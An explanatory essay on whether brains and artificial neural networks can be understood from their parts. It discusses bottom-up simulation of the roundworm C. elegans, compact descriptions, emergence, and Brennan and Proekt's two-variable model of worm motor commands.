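A language model's weights and input fix the probability of each possible next word, and a computer calculates those probabilities every time the model runs. Whether anyone can understand the model from its parts is in doubt. The parts of a chaotic network may also fix its future, but nobody can measure them accurately enough to calculate that future far ahead.

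Philosophers often express determination as supervenience, which means that the whole cannot differ unless the parts or their relations differ too. Those who accept determination still disagree about whether the parts also *cause* what the whole does. Rolls (2021) argues in *Mind Causality* that they don't, because neural and mental descriptions concern the same events at the same time. *A Neuroscience Levels of Explanation Approach to the Mind and the Brain* quotes the opposing view that events in the brain cause a pain much as a piston's molecular structure causes its solidity.

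### From parts to a simulation

The argument that we can understand a whole from its parts has four premises:

1. Researchers can learn the rule that each part follows.
2. They can learn how the parts connect.
3. The rules and connections together allow a simulation of the whole.
4. A working simulation gives an understanding of the whole.

In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Boyden and Körding (2025) defend the first three. Engineers can simulate a microchip or a bridge because they know how its components behave. Neuroscientists, by contrast, mostly observe an effect and then test a hypothesis about it. Boyden and Körding think this is inefficient because the brain has hundreds of regions, thousands of cell types and perhaps millions of types of molecule, so almost every hypothesis is wrong. They propose simulating brains from the neurons up, starting with the 302 neurons of the roundworm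 *C. elegans*.

The main objection to the first premise is that a neuron may not have a fixed rule. In *Beyond Mechanism*, Potter and Mitchell (2025) use the term "criteria" for the conditions that a neuron's inputs must meet before it fires. These criteria depend on the neuron's synapses and recent activity, and can change within milliseconds. We can keep the premise in principle by counting whatever changes the rule as another input, as with the chemicals that alter a lobster's neurons. But this makes the rule longer, and the researcher has to find everything that affects it.

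Boyden and Körding suggest two ways to simulate a network from its neurons. Researchers could map the molecules in every cell and calculate how the cell should behave. Or they could activate each neuron with light, record how the others respond, and build the simulation from the measured relationships. The second method doesn't require anyone to know why a neuron responds as it does.

Pessoa (2024) disputes the second premise in *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems*, arguing that researchers generally cannot list all the relevant parts of a biological system in advance, and that the relations between parts keep changing. There may also be too many relations to measure. Parker cites Koch's calculation that characterising all the direct connections in a system of 1,000 components would take 2,000 years. The calculation assumes that every component connects to every other, which Parker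 himself calls a straw man. If each of 1,000 neurons connects to only 50 others, there are 50,000 connections to measure instead of 999,000.

A modeller can also handle changing connections in principle, by letting each connection's strength vary with time, as Pessoa accepts. The worry that some parts have been left out is harder to dismiss, because even the worm's complete wiring diagram omitted the chemical signals that travel outside synapses.

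As for the third premise, simulated worms can already crawl. In *Dynamic Worm*, Shlizerman and Kim (2019) combined the connections of 279 neurons with models of the muscles and body, and made the simulated worm crawl by injecting simulated currents into neurons. But such models often include values that nobody has measured. *Forward and backward locomotion patterns in C. elegans* describes a model of 69 motor neurons and 95 muscle cells in which machine learning set the unmeasured values. The model produced the right muscle activity for moving forwards and backwards, except in part of the head. Since the researchers had trained it to produce those patterns, its success is only weak evidence that the patterns follow from the worm's real parts.

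Another difficulty is that the measurements come from different worms, and an average of several animals may not describe any of them. Brennan and Proekt (2019), in *A quantitative model of conserved macroscopic dynamics predicts future motor commands*, cite an example from crustaceans. Models of individual pacemaker neurons fired in bursts, but a model that used the neurons' average properties did not. Suppose a cell bursts only if two of its conductances multiply to about 10. If one animal's cell has values of 10 and 1, and another's has 1 and 10, both cells burst. A cell with the average values, 5.5 and 5.5, does not burst, because they multiply to about 30.

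Boyden and Körding would therefore measure each worm in several ways, and do this for many worms. They would then change the simulation, for example by removing an ion channel, and compare it with a real worm altered in the same way. A match would be much better evidence than crawling alone, though so far this is only a plan.

### When a simulation does not bring understanding

Artificial networks are a counterexample to the fourth premise. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, its designers know all its millions of weights and can run it whenever they like. Yet Lillicrap and Kording said nobody they knew felt they grasped how such a network tells a cat from a dog. Later research has produced short descriptions of many individual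 units in language models, but no equally short description of a whole model.

Lillicrap and Kording think that understanding a system requires a compact description of it, which some systems may not have. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go perfectly, and people have long tried, mostly without success, to distil the game into books.

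Recognising objects may be more like Go, because the world is full of particular facts. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No one could work these facts out from a general principle. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not easily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that even the compressed networks were not readable.

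Lillicrap and Kording also argue from the vast number of possible games of Go, but this argument is less convincing. In Nim, players take turns removing counters from heaps. The number of possible games grows without limit as the heaps get larger, yet a player can still win from any winning position by following one short rule. The failed attempts to simplify Go and image recognition are therefore better evidence than the number of possibilities. Someone might still succeed, and Lillicrap and Kording suggest a demanding test: a good enough description of a trained network would let programmers write an equally capable one without training it.

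A defender of the fourth premise could reply that a simulation is a tool for finding a simpler account. Researchers can repeat an experiment on it thousands of times and remove details until something stops working. In this way, Bast and colleagues reduced a detailed model of a cortical neuron to a weighted count of its inputs. Boyden and Körding similarly hope a simulated worm would reveal general patterns of wiring.

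This reply weakens the premise, because understanding then depends on whether a simpler account exists and whether someone finds it. It also explains how Kording could write both papers without contradicting himself. Lillicrap and Kording expect compact models to work where the task is simple, as in the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head moves. A worm's nervous system may be more like that reflex than like a network that recognises photographs.

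### Brette's cell membrane

Another objection to working from the parts up is that it can miss what matters about the whole. Brette's *What is computational neuroscience?* gives the example of a cell membrane, a closed surface made of fatty molecules called lipids. No part of a membrane is a closed surface, so no part is itself a membrane. Someone could study every lipid molecule without learning what a membrane is, even though the membrane is made of nothing else.

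Studying larger patches doesn't help either, because even a patch with almost all the molecules doesn't enclose anything. Brette concludes that a model with a few molecules arranged in a closed surface represents a membrane better than an enormous model with a gap in it. Similarly, he thinks a mouse is a better model of a human than half a human would be.

In this example, the parts still determine the whole, and the whole can still be computed from them, because the positions of the lipids determine whether the surface is closed. Suppose a computer represents the surface as a million small triangles joined along their edges. The surface is closed if every edge belongs to exactly two triangles. Removing one triangle leaves three edges that each belong to only one, so the computer can detect the gap. But the programmer has to know that closure matters, and can't learn this from a single triangle.

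The comparison with brains is limited because a surface is either closed or not, whereas part of a nervous system can keep some of the abilities of the whole. The snail's three breathing neurons, for example, kept their rhythm in a dish.

### Why behaviour needs its own study

In 2017, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues argued in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* that neuroscientists need to study behaviour in its own right, and usually before they study the neurons behind it. An experimenter may be able to switch a behaviour on and off with light without knowing the rules that would let a robot perform it. Krakauer and colleagues think that verbs such as "underlies" and "mediates" disguise this gap. Saying that a circuit underlies a behaviour often just repeats the finding that changing the circuit changes the behaviour.

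One example is the flocking of birds, which a computer can reproduce with a few rules. One of these rules is that each bird steers towards the average heading of its neighbours. Suppose three birds are flying at 10, 20 and 60 degrees, and each turns halfway towards their average of 30. Their new headings are 20, 25 and 45 degrees, so the spread has fallen from 50 degrees to 25. After five more turns it is less than 1 degree.

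Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody could discover this rule by dissecting a bird. That seems right, but the rule still describes what each bird does, and the flock's behaviour follows from it. The example is therefore good evidence that researchers need to watch the whole to find the right rules for the parts. It isn't evidence against explaining the whole by those rules.

The barn owl is a better example because the study of its behaviour led researchers to the right neurons. An owl can locate a sound in the dark from the difference between its arrival times at the two ears. In 1948 Jeffress suggested how a brain might do this:

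1. Signals from the two ears travel along paths that delay them by different amounts.
2. Each neuron in a row fires only when signals from both ears reach it together.
3. The position of the neuron that fires therefore indicates where the sound came from.

If a sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds before the right, it triggers the neuron whose path from the left ear takes 100 microseconds longer than its path from the right. Later experiments on owls largely confirmed this scheme. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone would have discovered it from recordings and anatomy alone. But gerbils solve the same problem differently, so researchers also had to examine the neurons to learn which method the owl uses.

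The neurobiologist Rafael Yuste told The Atlantic that this criticism misses the real gap in knowledge, which is how groups of neurons work. He compared recording from one neuron at a time to watching television through a single pixel. Krakauer replied that replacing "neuron" with "circuit" repeats the mistake. The model of the fly's visual system gives both views some support, because it could predict which directions cells prefer only when it had both the detailed wiring and a task.

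### Explaining how a network came to be

If the finished network has no short description, the process that produced it might. Lillicrap and Kording recommend understanding a network through three things: its architecture, which is the arrangement of its units; its objective, which is the score that training tries to improve; and its learning rule, which determines how the weights change. A common learning rule is

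$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $L$ is the network's error and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of each step. Suppose a unit multiplies its input by $w$ and should output 3 when the input is 1. If the error is $(w-3)^2$, its slope is $2(w-3)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, a weight that starts at 0 moves to 0.6, then 1.08, then 1.46, and eventually settles near 3. The rule explains why the weight ends up there, and it is just as short for a network with a billion weights.

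*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) applies these ideas to brains. Architecture corresponds to the structure a brain has before experience, the objective helps explain why neurons in a region respond to certain things, and the learning rule describes how the brain changes. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023) suggests comparing the changes in a circuit's synapses with those that different objectives would produce. According to the paper, it would be hard to imagine a more complete understanding of the circuit if the observed changes closely matched those produced by one objective.

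But a more complete understanding is easy to imagine. Knowing that a Go program's objective is to win doesn't explain why it preferred one move to another. The training recipe can help predict what would happen if the designers changed the objective or the data, but not what would happen if someone silenced a particular unit in the finished network. A doctor treating a stroke needs the second kind of prediction. Two networks with the same recipe can also turn out differently, as the 50 versions of the fly model did.

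The recipe for a human brain may not be short either. Lillicrap and Kording note that human DNA can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. For comparison, they cite an estimate that people learn a little over a megabyte about their own language. They expect the relevant part of the DNA to be much smaller than the maximum, because much of the genome is redundant or does not code for proteins. That is plausible, but the upper limit alone doesn't show that the recipe is short.

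Potter and Mitchell also think an explanation of behaviour should include how the brain came to be as it is. They distinguish a triggering cause, such as turning the key in a car, from a structuring cause, such as the wiring that makes the engine start when the key turns. Activating neurons with light reveals triggering causes. Potter and Mitchell object to three ways of reducing the full explanation to these:

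- **Vertical reduction** replaces thoughts and decisions with neural mechanisms.
- **Horizontal reduction** replaces the whole brain with a few of its parts.
- **Temporal reduction** replaces the animal's history with its present state.

The objection to temporal reduction is about explanation more than prediction. The past affects what a brain does now only through the traces it has left. If two brains were in exactly the same state, including every synapse, they would have the same prospects whatever their histories. A complete simulation of the present would therefore include everything needed for prediction. But it would not explain why the brain has these synapses and not others, which requires an account of learning and evolution.

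The philosopher Aliya Rumana replies in The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* that Potter and Mitchell overestimate the problem, because finding a triggering cause is often the first step towards finding a structuring one. For example, people can sometimes stop a movement after starting it. Brain scans pointed to a region at the front of the brain, and researchers then examined where it sends signals. They proposed that the command to stop takes a shorter path than the command to move. To use invented times, if the move command takes 200 milliseconds and the stop command sets out 100 milliseconds later but takes only 80, the stop command arrives 20 milliseconds earlier. Looking at one part of the brain therefore led researchers to an explanation based on how the parts connect.

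### Predicting a worm's commands from two variables

Brennan and Proekt described the activity of the worm's nervous system as a whole without first working out each neuron's rule. They used existing recordings of about 100 neurons in the head of each of five worms. The worms were held still, but their neurons produced the patterns that accompany forward and backward movement. Researchers could identify only 15 of the neurons with certainty in all five worms.

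A worm's own earlier neural activity was enough to identify when it began a command to move backwards, but averaging each neuron's activity across the other four worms did no better than chance. One neuron, RIML, behaved consistently within each worm but differently from worm to worm, even though the worms were genetically identical.

Brennan and Proekt instead looked for patterns in how activity changed over time:

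1. They described each moment by the activity of the 15 neurons and its rate of change, both at that moment and at five earlier times. This gave $15 \times 2 \times 6 = 180$ numbers.
2. They estimated the probability of moving from each state to others, on the assumption that similar states develop in similar ways.
3. They found that the activity kept travelling around two loops, so two variables were enough to describe it: which loop the worm was on and how far around it had gone.
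4. They ran the model forwards from a given position to predict what would happen next.

They then tested the model on recordings from 11 other worms. These recordings shared 8 to 13 neurons with the original set. Across different positions on the loop, the predicted and observed times until the command to move forwards had a correlation of 0.74. The predictions reached up to 30 seconds ahead and were better than those based only on how long backward commands usually last. In the original five worms, the researchers correctly identified the current command from the position on the loops 83 per cent of the time. When they built the loops from four worms and tested the fifth, the figure was 81 per cent.

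The 0.74 correlation compares averages for each position, so individual switches may be harder to predict. The worms also couldn't move, so the model predicted motor commands rather than movements. The command labels are another possible concern, because the researchers who made the recordings based them on neural activity, especially that of a neuron called AVA. But the predictions remained accurate when Brennan and Proekt removed AVA from the data.

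The result counts against the idea that understanding the whole usefully has to begin with an accurate account of each neuron. eLife's *Why a brain is more than the sum of its parts* suggests that evolution may explain why, since natural selection acts on behaviour and can leave individual neurons free to vary. It adds that researchers might one day model a human brain without knowing what each neuron is doing. This possibility is much more speculative, because a worm lying still has only a few commands to choose from.

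Lillicrap and Kording give a reason to doubt that such a simple description will work for larger brains. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and past events soon stop affecting them. But each neuron may be unique and still be affected by experiences dating back to the animal's birth.

The worm model also achieves only part of what understanding requires. It is compact and predicts what an undisturbed worm will do next, but it has no variable for a particular synapse, so it can't predict the effect of cutting one. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* calls models of this kind phenomenological, because they don't claim to reproduce the biological mechanism. Researchers can even model the worm's crawling without including any neurons. Stephens, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues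 (2011), in *The emergence of long timescales and stereotyped behaviors in C. elegans*, described the worm's body with four measures that captured about 95 per cent of the variation in its shape. Changes in these measures predicted the worm's abrupt reversals.

### Weak and strong emergence

A property is weakly emergent if no part has it alone but it follows from the parts and their relations, though finding it may require running a simulation. A property is strongly emergent if even all the facts about the parts and their relations would not fix it. Strong emergence contradicts determination, whereas weak emergence is compatible with all three claims.

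Most of the objections depend only on weak emergence. A membrane's closure follows from the positions of its lipids, and a flock's shared heading follows from how each bird steers. Lillicrap and Kording object only that a description may be too long for anyone to grasp. *Lost in translation* similarly calls a causal model with a thousand parameters "intellectually intractable".

Effects that run from a whole cell to its parts don't require strong emergence either. Pessoa discusses the standard model of the nerve impulse, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. The voltage across the cell's membrane opens and closes ion channels, which in turn change the voltage. Pessoa concludes that neither level is privileged. But a computer can calculate the impulse from the equations for the channels and the voltage, so it isn't strongly emergent.

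Potter and Mitchell's position comes closest to requiring strong emergence. They argue that because neurons are noisy, the microscopic details don't fully determine what happens next. This leaves what the physicist George Ellis calls "causal slack", which allows the system's organisation to influence the outcome. Neurons may also respond to a general pattern that many different detailed states could produce.

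Suppose three neurons each report correctly whether a light is on 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. A fourth neuron follows the majority. The probability that it is right is

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$$

The fourth neuron usually responds the same way whichever of the other neurons fire, as long as at least two do, so the majority predicts its response better than any single neuron does. But its 97.2 per cent reliability still follows from the reliability of the parts and the way they connect. Strong emergence would require the fourth neuron to be right at some other rate that no fact about the parts or their connections could explain. Noise gives no reason to expect this, because it means that the parts determine the probability of an outcome instead of the outcome itself.

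Potter and Mitchell also suggest that mental states influence neurons through their meaning. They acknowledge that this claim is controversial if it implies that a separate mental level acts on the neural level below. Rolls would reject that kind of influence. But scientists can use higher-level causes without settling this disagreement. *Causal Explanation from a Conceptual Engineering Perspective* gives the example of stressful life events, which affect the risk of depression. Reducing them could help people even if neurons fully determine how each person responds.

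### How the two questions fit together

Whether a neuron can be understood alone is a separate question from whether the whole system can be understood, so there are four possible combinations. In the table, understanding a neuron alone means finding a compact and correct input-output rule by studying the neuron in isolation. If it meant knowing the neuron's role, the first row would be empty, because describing a role requires mentioning the larger system.

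| | People understand the whole | People do not understand the whole |
|---|---|---|
| **They can understand the neuron alone** | How a barn owl locates a sound | How a trained network plays Go |
| **They cannot understand the neuron alone** | How a lobster's pyloric circuit keeps its rhythm | How the human cortex recognises a face |

An owl neuron that fires when two signals arrive together follows a simple rule, which a researcher could test by supplying the signals artificially. This rule and the signals' delays explain how a row of such neurons can locate a sound. A unit in a Go network follows an even simpler rule, but the network has too many units and weights for anyone to trace how they produce a move.

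The lobster's pacemaker neuron shows the opposite pattern. A researcher who studied it alone, without the chemicals that normally reach it, would get its rule wrong, yet the four-step cycle explains, at least in outline, how the circuit keeps its rhythm. In the human cortex, researchers lack both a rule for the single neuron and an explanation of the circuit. They found a short rule for layer 5 cells in the rat's cortex only after working out which inputs the surrounding network supplied, and there is no reason to expect human cells to be simpler. Nobody has a complete account of how human cortical cells work together to recognise a face.

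The two questions are connected through the first premise of the argument, since anyone who wants to explain the whole from its neurons needs the right rule for each one. They are still separate questions, because strong interactions can make single neurons harder to understand and the whole easier to describe. Suppose 100 neurons fire in independent rhythms. A researcher can study each one alone, but needs 100 numbers to say where they all are in their cycles. If connections lock the neurons into a shared rhythm, nobody can explain the timing of one without the others, but one number is enough to say where they all are in the cycle.

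The worm seems to be closer to the second case. Brennan and Proekt found that recording just one neuron was enough, for some neurons, to build a model about as good as the one based on 15, but only if the neuron was closely tied to the network that controls movement. A recording of ALA, a neuron with little part in the worm's crawling, gave almost no information about the rest.
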